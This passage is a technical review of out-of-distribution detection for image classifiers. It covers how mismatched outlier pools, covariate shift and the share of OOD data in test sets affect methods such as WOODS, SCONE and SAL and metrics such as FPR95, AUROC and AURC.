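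Then people stop uploading pictures of lorries and start uploading pictures of furniture, always taken indoors. The same rule now accepts every OOD upload, while accepting half of all pictures at random would let in only half of them. Changing π̂ changes the gap between the two estimated ratios, but the outdoor ratio stays higher. Adding more of the old uploads to the pool only strengthens the evidence for this order, which is wrong for the new uploads.

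A change in the OOD share does much less damage. If lorries go from 20% to 40% of uploads, g stays the same for every picture, so the developer needs to adjust at most the weight on g and the threshold.

An operator with a recent sample of uploads can roughly tell the two changes apart. If only the share has changed, from π to some higher value ρ, no kind of picture can be more than ρ/π times as common as it was in the old pool, because the new density divided by the old one, [(1 − ρ) + ρg]/[(1 − π) + πg], stays below ρ/π however large g is. So if the OOD share has doubled and pictures of sofas are ten times as common as before, the source has changed too, and the operator should train on the recent sample.

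The indoor sofa was at least a kind of scene that the labelled data covered, but some new outliers may look like nothing in either sample. The logistic loss averages only over labelled pictures and pool pictures, so a network can fit both samples perfectly while giving such an input any score. The score depends on how the network's features generalise. A bus will probably score close to the lorries, but the algebra doesn't determine a sofa's score, so we need experiments to find it.

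Partial mismatch is probably more common than a complete change of source. Suppose a detector accepts 1% of outliers of the kinds in its training pool and 70% of outliers of other kinds. If one in ten OOD uploads is of a new kind, the detector accepts 7.9% of OOD uploads overall, and almost nine in ten of the accepted ones are of the new kind.

### The same test outliers with two different pools

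The clearest experiment is by Katz-Samuels and colleagues, who tested WOODS on five OOD sets, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and π at 0.1. In the mismatched runs, the pool's outliers came from 300K Random Images. The table gives FPR95 in percent, and its last column is for the energy score of an ordinary classifier trained without a pool.

| Test outliers | WOODS, matched | WOODS, mismatched | Outlier Exposure, matched | Outlier Exposure, mismatched | Energy, no pool |
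|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.52 | 71.67 | 1.57 | 79.56 | 85.82 |
| Cropped scenes (LSUN-C) | 0.93 | 15.03 | 3.83 | 58.53 | 35.32 |
| Resized scenes (LSUN-R) | 0.38 | 59.27 | 0.93 | 76.86 | 79.47 |
| Textures | 17.92 | 61.38 | 27.89 | 74.63 | 79.41 |
| Places365 | 37.90 | 64.19 | 60.24 | 78.52 | 80.56 |

WOODS accepts about one house number in 200 when the pool contains house numbers, but seven in ten when the pool contains the same share of random images instead. Raising that share doesn't make up for the wrong source, since WOODS still accepts 62.13% of house numbers when the pool consists entirely of random images.

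The two sets of runs also differ in training length and in the variety of their pools. The matched networks trained for 100 epochs and the mismatched ones for 50, but this difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 71 points. Variety could matter more. House numbers look similar, so a few examples represent most of them. Random images are so varied that the mismatched detector accepts 55.51% of held-out images from the same collection, so part of the gap may come from a pool that is hard to learn from. Training on one narrow source and testing on another, such as textures and then house numbers, would help separate the effect of mismatch from that of variety.

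A mismatched pool is still better than no pool if the score stays the same. On all five sets, WOODS with random images accepts 14 to 20 percentage points fewer outliers than the plain energy score, even though WOODS trained on 25,000 labelled pictures and the plain classifier on 50,000. Outlier Exposure gains less from its mismatched pool, improving on top-class probability alone by 4 to 9 points.

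Other detectors that use no pool are harder to beat. On house numbers, the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the known classes, has an FPR95 of 57.52%. ASH, which modifies a trained network's activations before scoring an input, reaches 21.36% in the comparison by Du and colleagues. Averaged over the five sets, ASH accepts 42.81% of outliers, mismatched WOODS 54.3% and matched WOODS 11.53%. The difference in labelled data favours ASH, and mismatched WOODS beats ASH on places and resized scenes. Still, a developer who suspects a mismatch should compare the pool-based detector with a good one that needs no pool. Narasimhan and colleagues see a similar pattern in SCOD and think the likely cause is a poor density ratio learned from the wrong outliers.

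The harm from a mismatch also depends on the ID data. With CIFAR-10 in place of CIFAR-100, WOODS accepts 0.15% of house numbers with a matched pool and 5.70% with random images. Its average over the five sets rises from 3.77% to 9.64%. That is still slightly better than the 10.30% of the best detector without a pool in Du and colleagues' comparison, so the mismatched pool would be worth keeping on this easier task.

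### Why some detectors might lose less

Katz-Samuels and colleagues argue that the energy score gives WOODS some protection against outliers unlike those in its pool. Ordinary classifier training raises the class scores of ID inputs, so an input with no high class score has high energy even if the network never trained on an outlier. On CIFAR-100, the plain energy score accepts 72.12% of outliers on average, which is poor but better than the 95% a random score would accept. Training on a pool then improves a score that already partly separates outliers from ID inputs.

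Their variant with a separate detector has no such starting point. It passes the classifier's features through a small network with 300 hidden units, which learns about outliers only from the pool. With matched sources, the variant does better than WOODS, averaging 7.80% against 11.53%. Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect it to do worse under mismatch and report seeing this in some experiments, but they give no figures.

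SAL is a partial check, because its detector is also a separate layer on the classifier's features. Du and colleagues trained it with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and random images in the pool, at π = 0.1, and tested it on the other five sources. The matched columns come from the main comparisons.

| Test outliers | SAL, matched | SAL, mismatched | WOODS, matched | WOODS, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
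| House numbers | 0.02 | 4.94 | 0.15 | 5.70 |
| Cropped scenes | 0.07 | 2.73 | 0.22 | 1.31 |
| Resized scenes | 0.01 | 3.46 | 0.03 | 4.13 |
| Textures | 0.90 | 11.60 | 5.95 | 17.92 |
| Places365 | 2.57 | 14.76 | 12.49 | 19.14 |
| Average | 0.71 | 7.50 | 3.77 | 9.64 |

SAL accepts fewer of the unseen outliers than WOODS on four of the five sets, so a separate layer can carry over to new sources. But the change of outliers raises SAL's average error about tenfold, compared with a factor of 2.6 for WOODS. The ranking also depends on the measure, since WOODS has the higher AUROC on house numbers and on both sets of scenes. AUROC is the chance that a random ID input gets a more ID-like score than a random OOD input. This comparison is only weak evidence about separate layers, because SAL also filters its pool first, unlike WOODS.

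Du and colleagues also tested a milder mismatch, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and two versions of Tiny ImageNet, one cropped and one resized, as the outliers. SAL accepts 43.11% of the resized pictures after training on a pool with cropped ones, and 19.30% of the cropped pictures after training on a pool with resized ones. The better of two rival methods accepts 57.52% and 29.48%, respectively.

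Drawing the pool's outliers from the same source as the test set's doesn't make detection easy if the outliers resemble the ID data, so a fresher pool would not remove this difficulty. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the source of outliers in both the pool and the test set, SAL accepts 24.51% of outliers and WOODS accepts 38.92%. SAL's rate is higher than on any of the five mismatched sources in the table. When Du and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 50 known and 50 unknown classes, the rates were 29.71% for SAL and 41.28% for WOODS.

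### Apple leaves and everything else

All of these tests use small benchmark pictures. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tests WOODS on 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, which a classifier sorts into healthy leaves and four diseases. The pool combined 1,505 leaf pictures with 1,600 from ImageNet-O, a collection of pictures that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence, so π was about one half. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers from other collections. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

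| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | none | 100.0 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | none | 90.4 | 66.0 | 74.5 |
| WOODS | unmarked, in a pool | 85.8 | 59.7 | 84.7 |
| Outlier Exposure | marked | 55.1 | 27.6 | 84.7 |
| Energy fine-tuning | marked | 30.6 | 23.1 | 21.2 |
| Extra "OOD" class | marked | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

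WOODS improves on top-class probability, but separate outputs trained without outlier data come close to it on cars and textures and beat it on flowers. Mismatch seems to have hurt WOODS here too, but it may not be the whole explanation, because the mismatched outliers evidently contained enough information to detect all three. The network with an extra class (last row) learned from the same ImageNet-O pictures and accepted almost no cars, textures or flowers.

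Shah treats the last row as an upper bound because that method uses labelled outliers. But Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same labelled outliers and did far worse. One possible explanation is that apple leaves form such a narrow ID set that varied outliers are enough to teach a network to tell a leaf from anything else. The extra-class network also started from general ImageNet weights, while the other methods that trained on outliers started from the finished leaf classifier.

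Training problems may account for much of WOODS's weak result. With Shah's first settings, the penalty for rejecting too many leaves kept growing, validation accuracy fell by 20%, and the energy of leaf pictures rose from −8 towards zero. Shah stabilised training by making the penalty updates a hundred times smaller, capping the penalty weight, and allowing 10% of leaf pictures to be rejected instead of 5%. A matched run, with cars in both the pool and the test set, would show how much of the remaining error comes from the difference between the pool's outliers and those in the test set.

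Shah expects real logs to contain a larger share of outliers, which would help WOODS, but Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect most logged inputs to be in-distribution. Their house-number results also suggest that a larger share of outliers would help only a little if those outliers differ from the ones met later.

### Familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions

The OOD inputs discussed so far were all ones the classifier should reject. But any input from another distribution is OOD, including a picture of a cat in heavy snow when the labelled pictures show cats only in good weather. "Cat" is still one of the classifier's labels, and its owners may want it to give that label.

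Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, divide the OOD inputs accordingly. Under *covariate shift*, the classes stay the same but the pictures look different, as with the cat in snow. Under *semantic shift*, the picture shows an unknown class, as with the lorry. Their pool has three parts:

P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s)P_in + π_c·P_covariate + π_s·P_semantic.

The pool OOD share π is the sum π_c + π_s, so two pools with the same π can call for very different behaviour.

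WOODS handles such a pool badly because its objective is to accept as few pool inputs as possible. Let a, b_c and b_s be the acceptance rates for ID, covariate-shifted and semantic-shifted inputs. The objective is then

(1 − π_c − π_s)·a + π_c·b_c + π_s·b_s.

In Bai and colleagues' main experiments, π_c is 0.5 and π_s is 0.1, so rejecting another tenth of the snowy cats improves the objective five times as much as rejecting another tenth of the lorries. Training also raises the energy of the snowy cats, which lowers all their class scores and makes the label less reliable.

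Extending the earlier cost-based model shows what the best rule needs instead. This calculation is not from the paper. Let ρ_c and ρ_s be the test shares of the two kinds of shifted input, with densities p_c and p_s, and let

p_known(x) = (1 − ρ_c − ρ_s)·p_in(x) + ρ_c·p_c(x)

be the combined density of all pictures that show a known class. With the same losses as before, the best rule rejects x when

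r_known(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃)·ρ_s·p_s(x)/p_known(x) > ε₁,

where r_known(x) is the chance that the label is wrong if x shows a known class. The form is the same, but the snowy cats have moved from the top of the density ratio to the bottom. Labelled pictures and a pool can't supply this ratio by themselves. They reveal that some pictures are more common in the pool than in the labelled set, but not whether those pictures show a known class.

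### An energy margin

SCONE, the method of Bai and colleagues, gets around this by assuming that a covariate-shifted picture lies close to ID pictures of the same class in the network's feature space. WOODS lets at most 5% of labelled inputs have energy above zero. SCONE lowers that threshold to a negative number η, the *margin*, while still trying to push the energy of pool inputs above zero. With η = 0, SCONE is the same as WOODS.

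Lower energy means higher class scores. If the scores change smoothly, a snowy cat close to an ordinary cat also gets a high "cat" score and low energy. A lorry is further away, so training can still raise its energy.

Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes. Suppose that every shifted input lies within a distance δ of an ID input with the same label, that the difference between the two class scores changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that all ID inputs meet both limits. Then the classifier labels every shifted input correctly and accepts it if

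η < −log 2 − Lδ/2.

If Lδ is 4, for example, η has to be below −2.69.

The theorem supports the claim about correct labels, but it can't show that SCONE separates snowy cats from lorries. Its set-up fixes the two class scores at f/2 and −f/2, so the energy is −log(e^(f/2) + e^(−f/2)). This never exceeds −log 2, which is below the threshold of zero, so the detector accepts every input, including lorries.

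The experiments measure both, using CIFAR-10 as the ID data, CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise as the covariate-shifted inputs, and pictures of house numbers as the semantic outliers, with π_s fixed at 0.1. The table shows results for different values of π_c, with all figures in percent.

| π_c | Noisy pictures labelled correctly, WOODS | Noisy pictures labelled correctly, SCONE | FPR95, WOODS | FPR95, SCONE |
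|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.44 | 76.52 | 1.18 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 73.65 | 78.27 | 1.47 | 10.61 |
| 0.2 | 65.55 | 80.70 | 2.19 | 9.97 |
| 0.5 | 52.76 | 84.69 | 2.11 | 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 52.84 | 86.18 | 1.80 | 13.68 |

An ordinary classifier trained without a pool labels 75.05% of the noisy pictures correctly. At π_c = 0.5, WOODS trained with the pool scores 22 points lower than this, and SCONE almost 10 points higher. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changes. The weight π_c in the objective is a more likely cause of WOODS's decline than the one Bai and colleagues suggest, which is that a larger π_c means a more severe shift. The individual pictures are no noisier when π_c is larger.

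SCONE's better labelling comes with weaker outlier detection. At π_c = 0.5, moving η from 0 to −10 raises the FPR95 on house numbers from 2.11% to 10.86%, and moving it to −20 raises it to 19.04% without improving the labels. SCONE at −10 is still much better on house numbers than the plain energy score, which uses no pool and accepts 35.59% of them. On other sources it gains little or nothing. It accepts 37.56% of places, compared with 40.14% for the energy score, and 10.23% of cropped scenes, compared with 8.26%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SCONE labels 65.34% of noisy pictures correctly and WOODS 44.46%, but SCONE accepts 27.13% of plant outliers and WOODS 10.50%. SCONE improved on WOODS in both respects only in a small test with handwritten digits.

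The accuracy figures also count a noisy picture as a success if the classifier labels it correctly, even when the detector would reject it. An owner who wants an abstaining classifier to handle snowy pictures of cats needs to know what fraction it both accepts and labels correctly, which could be well below 84.69%.

### Deciding what to reject

Narasimhan and colleagues use the opposite convention in a test that counts corrupted CIFAR-100 images as OOD. Their objective penalises accepting an OOD input equally whether or not the predicted label is right. A rule that learns from a pool to recognise and reject corrupted images does well on this test, but doing so would defeat the purpose of SCONE.

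Either convention can make sense. If noise means a scanner is faulty, a hospital may want a person to see every affected image, including those the classifier would get right. The owners of an animal site probably want a label for the cat in snow. Both have to choose a convention before comparing methods, because a method with low error under one may do badly under the other.

Owners who want shifted pictures labelled can also add information the pool lacks. The human-feedback method mentioned earlier works with the same three-part pool, so a person can mark the snowy cat as a cat. Another option is to alter the labelled pictures during training, which brings some of the shifted inputs into the training distribution. Shah already rotated, blurred and recoloured the leaf pictures. Stronger changes made the leaves unrecognisable, so Shah did not test SCONE. This option covers only changes a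 developer can imitate, such as blur, which is much easier to imitate than snow.

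## Choosing the share of OOD data in the test set

After deciding which inputs count as OOD, developers must choose how many to include in the test set. This number determines ρ, and changing ρ can change which method performs best, even with the same models and images.

### Where test shares come from

Often nobody chooses ρ, and it depends on how many pictures each dataset contains. *OpenOOD* (2022), which introduced a shared benchmark for OOD detectors, describes the common practice of using one whole dataset as the ID data and other whole datasets with none of its classes as the OOD data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an update of that benchmark, pairs the same 45,000 ImageNet pictures with 49,000 OOD pictures from SSB-Hard in one test and with 5,879 from NINCO in another. NINCO is small because people selected its pictures by hand, so ρ is 52% in the first test and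 12% in the second.

Another convention is to make half of the test set OOD. Narasimhan and colleagues discard images from the larger of the in-distribution and OOD sets until the two are the same size, and in their ImageNet tests they draw at most 5,000 images from each.

| Test | ID pictures | OOD pictures | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narasimhan and colleagues, main tests | equal numbers | equal numbers | 50% |
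| Zhang and colleagues, ImageNet and SSB-Hard | 45,000 | 49,000 | 52% |
| Zhang and colleagues, ImageNet and NINCO | 45,000 | 5,879 | 12% |
| Liang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Liang and colleagues, ImageNet and OpenImage-O | 50,000 | 17,256 | 26% |
| Rozumnyi and colleagues, ImageNet and Fi-ImageNet-1k | 48,365 | 655 | 1.3% |

The tests in the fourth and fifth rows come from *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024), which also includes a larger ImageNet test. That test adds 19 corrupted copies of every ID picture, or 950,000 copies. Pictures of unknown classes then make up 1.7% of the test set, but ρ is 95% if corrupted pictures also count as OOD.

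A third approach is to try several shares. Narasimhan and colleagues repeat one experiment with ρ at 1%, 25%, 75% and 99%. They suggest estimating the share from logs but give no figure from a real system.

The OOD share has been measured for ImageNet, which is a curated collection rather than a stream of uploads. ReImageNet, an earlier project, relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures and left 2,597 without a class. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) had annotators re-examine these. They found that 655 showed something outside the 1,000 classes, 962 showed a known class after all, and 980 remained ambiguous. The OOD share of the validation set is therefore at least 1.3%, and about 3.3% if all the ambiguous pictures are OOD.

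Those 655 pictures had passed a human check when ImageNet was built, so an unfiltered log could easily contain a higher share of OOD pictures. The supposedly clean ImageNet validation set also already contains about as many OOD pictures as someone would add by mixing in 1%.

The pictures are also unusually hard to detect as OOD. With EVA02-L, a strong network, the best of 21 detectors accepts 65.0% of them at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, compared with 16.9% of NINCO images. A test set with a realistic share of OOD data can still be too easy if its outliers come from another source.

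### Rates that don't depend on the mixture

A metric is unaffected by ρ if each rate it uses is computed on only ID or only OOD inputs. FPR95 is an example, since ID inputs alone set its threshold. AUROC is also unaffected, because it compares one random ID input with one random OOD input. So are the error rate on accepted ID inputs and the area score of Franc and colleagues.

The number of OOD pictures does affect the noise in FPR95. The standard error of FPR95 on the 655 pictures of Fi-ImageNet-1k is at most 1.95 percentage points, by the same formula as for a hand count of OOD pictures.

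Rozumnyi and colleagues checked this on 14 other OOD sets by drawing 1,000 random subsets of the same size, 655 pictures, from each. They did this for eight networks, always with the same ID data and threshold. The average over the subsets was always within 0.13 points of the result on the full set. The standard deviation between subsets, averaged over the OOD sets, was 1.39 to 1.80 points depending on the network, while the spread between different OOD sets was 12.7 to 16.4 points.

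A sample of 655 pictures is plenty to show that one OOD set is harder than another. It is less useful for choosing between the leading detectors, which are less than three points apart on Fi-ImageNet-1k for every network. Some of the noise cancels when two detectors are tested on the same pictures. By a rough calculation that isn't in the paper, if they disagree on a tenth of the 655, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points.

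The noise is much worse when the test set and ρ are both small. Narasimhan and colleagues keep 9,500 CIFAR-100 test pictures after setting some aside, so an OOD share of 1% means only about 96 OOD pictures. The standard error of an acceptance rate measured on so few can reach 5 percentage points.

### What changes with the mixture

Any metric that pools ID and OOD inputs depends on ρ. The rule from the earlier coverage example rejects 10% of ID inputs and 80% of OOD inputs. Its AUROC and FPR95 are the same on every website, but the share of inputs sent to a reviewer, and the share of those that are OOD, would differ greatly between websites.

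| ρ | Traffic rejected | OOD share of rejected inputs | OOD share of accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.7% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 89% | 18% |

At ρ = 0.01, most of the pictures that reach the reviewer are ordinary animals, and at ρ = 0.5 hardly any are.

Fixing the rejection rate instead can force the model to accept OOD inputs. Suppose reviewers can look at 20 of every 100 uploads and half of the uploads are OOD. Even a perfect detector would send them only 20 of the 50 OOD pictures, so 30 of the 80 accepted pictures, or 37.5%, would be OOD. In general, when the rejection rate β is below the OOD share ρ, at least (ρ − β)/(1 − β) of accepted inputs are OOD. If only a tenth of uploads are OOD, the same detector sends all 10 to reviewers, who can still look at 10 other uploads, such as blurred cats. At a 20% rejection rate, the test therefore measures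 only OOD detection when ρ = 0.5, but also measures how well the model rejects hard in-distribution inputs when ρ = 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve alongside AUROC and FPR95, with OOD as the positive class. A random detector scores about ρ, the OOD share of the test set, on this measure. Since ρ is 52% on SSB-Hard and 12% on NINCO, scores on the two sets aren't comparable. Their formal definition of OOD detection also implicitly assumes a mixture of OOD and ID data. It minimises the OOD acceptance rate divided by the sum of the OOD and ID acceptance rates, which equals the OOD share of accepted inputs only if ρ is 0.5.

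AUROC depends on ρ when it measures how well a score separates correct predictions from failures, as it does in some papers on selective classification. In a mixed test set, the failures are OOD inputs and misclassified ID inputs. If the classifier gets 10% of ID inputs wrong, OOD inputs make up 9% of the failures at ρ = 0.01 and 91% at ρ = 0.5. As ρ increases, AUROC therefore rises for a score that is good at finding only OOD inputs and falls for one that is good at finding only misclassified ID inputs.

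This probably explains why the ranking of confidence scores changed between Liang and colleagues' tests. They compared ten scores on one ImageNet classifier, using the area under the curve of risk against coverage. A score based on the distance to the nearest known examples ranked eighth on ID pictures alone, first when they added OpenImage-O, and sixth when they also added the corrupted pictures. The classifier mislabels about 5,600 of the 50,000 ID pictures, so the 17,256 OpenImage-O pictures account for three quarters of the failures in the test that combines the two sets. The move from first to sixth is harder to interpret, because the corrupted pictures change the kinds of input as well as the share of unknown classes.

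### The argument over area metrics

Many papers on selective classification summarise a method by the area under its risk-coverage curve, usually called AURC. This is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all coverages. AUC-RC, the version that Narasimhan and colleagues use for SCOD, also counts accepted OOD inputs as mistakes.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this average gives too much weight to confident mistakes. If N test inputs are ranked from most to least confident and the classifier mislabels the one at rank i, that mistake counts in every accepted group of size i or more. AURC divides the number of mistakes in each group by the group's size, so this mistake adds roughly ln(N/i)/N to the average. A mistake one hundredth of the way down the ranking therefore counts 6.6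 times as much as one halfway down.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by N, the total number of inputs, at every threshold. This gives the probability that an input is both accepted and wrong. An error at rank i then adds about (1 − i/N)/N to the area, so an error near the top of the confidence ranking counts only twice as much as one in the middle. They call this area AUGRC and interpret it as the average risk of an undetected failure. In their tests with 13 confidence scores, switching to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five of six datasets.

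Their objection matters more in a mixed test set, because networks are often confident about OOD inputs. Suppose 1% of test inputs are OOD. If they are ranked randomly, they contribute 0.01 to AURC. If they all have the highest confidence, they contribute 5.6 times as much, or 0.056. The same change only doubles their contribution to AUGRC, from 0.005 to 0.01. These figures are calculated here, not taken from the paper. AURC can therefore be sensitive to OOD inputs even when ρ is small.

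AUGRC still depends on ρ. If a fraction e of all test inputs are failures, even a perfect ranking has an AUGRC of e²/2. For a classifier that mislabels 10% of ID inputs, this minimum is 0.006 at ρ = 0.01 and 0.15 at ρ = 0.5.

The dispute also doesn't matter when methods are compared at a single coverage, because they all accept the same number of inputs, and dividing by that number or by N gives the same ranking. An operator who knows the review budget can compare methods at the matching coverage and ignore the area under the curve.

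### A sweep that reverses the ranking

The experiment by Narasimhan and colleagues shows how much ρ can matter. The ID data is CIFAR-100, and the weight c_fn on accepted OOD inputs is 0.75. The training pool is 90% OOD, with outliers from 300K Random Images, and only the test mixture varies.

The table gives AUC-RC for resized scenes (LSUN-R), where lower is better. The coupled loss trains one network with an extra "reject" output that competes with the classes. The pool-trained additive rule is Algorithm 1 from the earlier section on density ratios. The last two rows give the score of a classifier that never mislabels an ID input, with the OOD inputs ranked at random in one row and perfectly in the other. These two rows are not from the paper.

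| Method | ρ = 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 0.065 | 0.221 | 0.388 | 0.559 | 0.734 |
| Coupled loss, pool-trained | 0.103 | 0.131 | 0.212 | 0.374 | 0.715 |
| Additive rule, pool-trained | 0.062 | 0.099 | 0.187 | 0.351 | 0.709 |
| No ID errors, random order | 0.008 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.563 | 0.743 |
| No ID errors, perfect order | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.115 | 0.303 | 0.708 |

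(The caption of the published table repeats the 50% share of the main experiment, but its headings give the shares above. The values for ρ = 0.5 come from the main experiment.)

Plain top-class probability is clearly better than the coupled loss at ρ = 0.01 and clearly worse at ρ = 0.25. Linear interpolation between the two shares puts the crossing near 8%, well within the range a real site might have. On house numbers, top-class probability is still better at ρ = 0.25 (0.166 against 0.175) but worse by ρ = 0.5 (0.307 against 0.287).

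At ρ = 0.01, ranking the OOD inputs at random would add only about 0.0075 to the score. The coupled loss leads at higher shares, so it must rank resized scenes better than random, and its deficit of 0.038 must come from the ID pictures. Its scores on the other OOD sets support this, since all five lie between 0.103 and 0.106. AUC-RC doesn't show whether its classifier makes more mistakes or is worse at detecting them.

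At ρ = 0.99, every method in the experiment scores between 0.709 and 0.739 on every OOD set. Almost every accepted input is OOD until the rule has rejected nearly everything, and each accepted OOD input adds a loss of 0.75, so the average loss stays just below 0.75 at most coverages. Scores can therefore differ very little between methods: the last two rows show a gap of only 0.035 between a random order and a perfect one.

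These rows also partly justify the convention of making half the test set OOD. The gap between random and perfect order is 0.75 · (1 − ρ) · ln(1/(1 − ρ)), which is largest at ρ = 0.63 and almost as large at 0.5. A balanced test set is therefore a sensible choice for telling OOD detectors apart, but a poor one for predicting which method will work best on a site where one upload in fifty is OOD.

Comparisons along a row mean very little. The score for top-class probability rises from 0.065 to 0.734 because the test inputs change, not because the abstention rule gets better or worse.

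### The metric and the objective use different weights

The SCOD objective that the additive rule minimises puts a weight of 1 − c on P_in(wrong label and accepted) and c on P_out(accepted), where c is short for c_fn. AUC-RC, on the other hand, uses counts. At each rejection rate, it adds up (1 − c) for every accepted ID mistake and c for every accepted OOD input, and divides by the number of accepted inputs. Out of N test inputs, (1 − ρ)N are ID and ρN are OOD, so the sum divided by N is

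(1 − c)(1 − ρ) · P_in(wrong label and accepted) + cρ · P_out(accepted).

Dividing by the number accepted can't change the order of methods at a fixed rejection rate, but the factors 1 − ρ and ρ can. The objective and the metric weight the mistakes in the same proportion only if ρ = 0.5. At any other share, AUC-RC corresponds to the objective with a different weight c′, where

c′/(1 − c′) = [c/(1 − c)] · [ρ/(1 − ρ)].

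This derivation isn't in the paper. Narasimhan and colleagues train on an objective that doesn't match the metric they evaluate with. Neither is wrong, since the objective suits a user who cares about rates and the metric suits one who cares about counts.

Inputs A and B from the earlier comparison of objectives show the consequence with c = 0.75. A is a blurred cat (r = 0.9, g = 0.1) and B is a soft toy (r = 0.1, g = 2). The third column uses the best rule for the objective under a cap on all rejections. The fourth column gives the rejection order with the lowest AUC-RC, which rejects the inputs with the highest average cost first.

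| ρ | c′ | Rejected first under the objective | Rejected first for the best AUC-RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | toy | cat |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | toy | toy |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | toy | toy |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | cat | toy |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | cat | toy |

At both ends of the sweep, a method that solved the training problem perfectly would lose points for doing so. A developer who cares about counts can fix this by replacing c with c′ in the objective, which requires an estimate of ρ.

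The additive rule seems to have kept its lead despite the mismatch. The sweep covers five OOD sets at four shares, and in 19 of the 20 tests one of the three versions of the rule has the best score or ties for it. The exception is pictures of places at ρ = 0.75, where the coupled loss and Outlier Exposure both score 0.487 and the best version of the rule scores 0.489. This count slightly overstates the rule's advantage, because the best version varies from test to test and a user would have to choose one in advance. On house numbers, the best version at ρ = 0.25, 0.75 and 0.99 doesn't use the pool.

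### How much the assumed share matters

If the rule is as robust to errors in the supplied value of ρ as Narasimhan and colleagues report, a rough estimate may be enough for an operator to use it. The sweep can't confirm this robustness because it always supplies the correct value.

The rule should be somewhat robust to a wrong ρ. The search for λ still meets the rejection budget, so a wrong ρ affects which inputs the rule rejects but not how many. It is also unlikely to change the order of many inputs when most outliers resemble a lorry with g = 50 and most ID pictures have g near zero. Only pairs like the blurred cat and the soft toy might swap places. When the budget is large, λ is small and the weight on g is close to c whatever ρ is.

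But stable AUC-RC scores would be weak evidence that the assumed share doesn't matter. Suppose ρ is really 0.75. With the right value, the rule rejects the cat before the toy, which is best for the objective but worse for AUC-RC. If the developer wrongly enters 0.5, the rule rejects the toy first and its AUC-RC improves. In a real test, gains like this could hide the harm a wrong value does to the objective. AUC-RC also averages over every rejection rate, including many at which the assumed share makes little difference.

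A better check would supply wrong values of ρ and measure the objective itself at one or two realistic budgets. Until someone reports such a test, it seems reasonable to trust the claim for easy outliers but doubt it for outliers that resemble the ID data.

### Results that readers can convert

An author doesn't have to guess every reader's ρ. At a given threshold, three rates are enough: the fraction φ of ID inputs accepted, the fraction m of ID inputs both accepted and mislabelled, and the fraction b of OOD inputs accepted. The share of accepted inputs that are mistakes of either kind is then

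[(1 − ρ)m + ρb] / [(1 − ρ)φ + ρb].

With φ = 0.9, m = 0.06 and b = 0.2, this comes to 8.9% at ρ = 0.1 and 23.6% at ρ = 0.5. If a paper reports the three rates at a range of thresholds, readers can draw the curve for their own site.

The same idea reduces noise at small shares. To imitate ρ = 0.01, an author can keep all the OOD pictures and give each one a small weight, instead of discarding all but 96. With 10,000 OOD pictures, the standard error of the OOD acceptance rate is at most 0.5 percentage points, compared with up to 5 for 96 pictures.

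The remaining difficulty is that b averages over whatever outliers the author collected. *In or Out?* (2023), the paper that introduced NINCO, points out that for many applications no fixed distribution can describe the OOD inputs a system will receive. It recommends publishing results for each OOD class separately, so that readers can check the classes that matter to them.

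## How mismatched mixtures distort comparisons

Readers who have the right rates can adjust a published result to the share of out-of-distribution data in their own test set, but they can't adjust it to a different training pool, because training on a different pool produces a different abstention rule. A method's score can therefore change between experiments that use different pools, even if the method stays the same.

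### Two changes at once

Narasimhan and colleagues provide the clearest case. They trained their additive rule on half of the CIFAR-100 training images and a pool of equal size, then tested it on sets that were half OOD. In one comparison, the pool was 90% OOD, and its outliers came from either 300K Random Images or Open Images, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Neither source supplied any of the test outliers. In a second comparison, the pool was 10% OOD, and its outliers came from the same dataset as the test outliers.

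The table reports AUC-RC (lower is better) with a weight of 0.75 on accepted OOD inputs. The last column reports the version of the additive rule that uses the residual score and needs no pool.

| Test outliers | Pool 90% OOD, random images | Pool 90% OOD, Open Images | Pool 10% OOD, test source | No pool, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.289 | 0.315 | 0.221 | 0.205 |
| Places | 0.305 | 0.182 | 0.199 | 0.324 |
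| Cropped scenes | 0.243 | 0.267 | 0.209 | 0.240 |
| Resized scenes | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.215 | 0.321 |
| Textures | 0.249 | 0.292 | 0.218 | 0.264 |

A developer who saw only the results for a pool of random images would have little reason to collect a pool. With random images, the pool-trained rule beats every other method only on resized scenes and ties for first on places. When the outliers in the pool come from the test source instead, it beats every other method on every test set except house numbers.

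Between the first and third columns, the score improves from 0.289 to 0.221 on house numbers and from 0.305 to 0.199 on places, but it gets worse on resized scenes, from 0.187 to 0.215. The residual rule scores 0.205 on house numbers in both comparisons because it does not use a pool.

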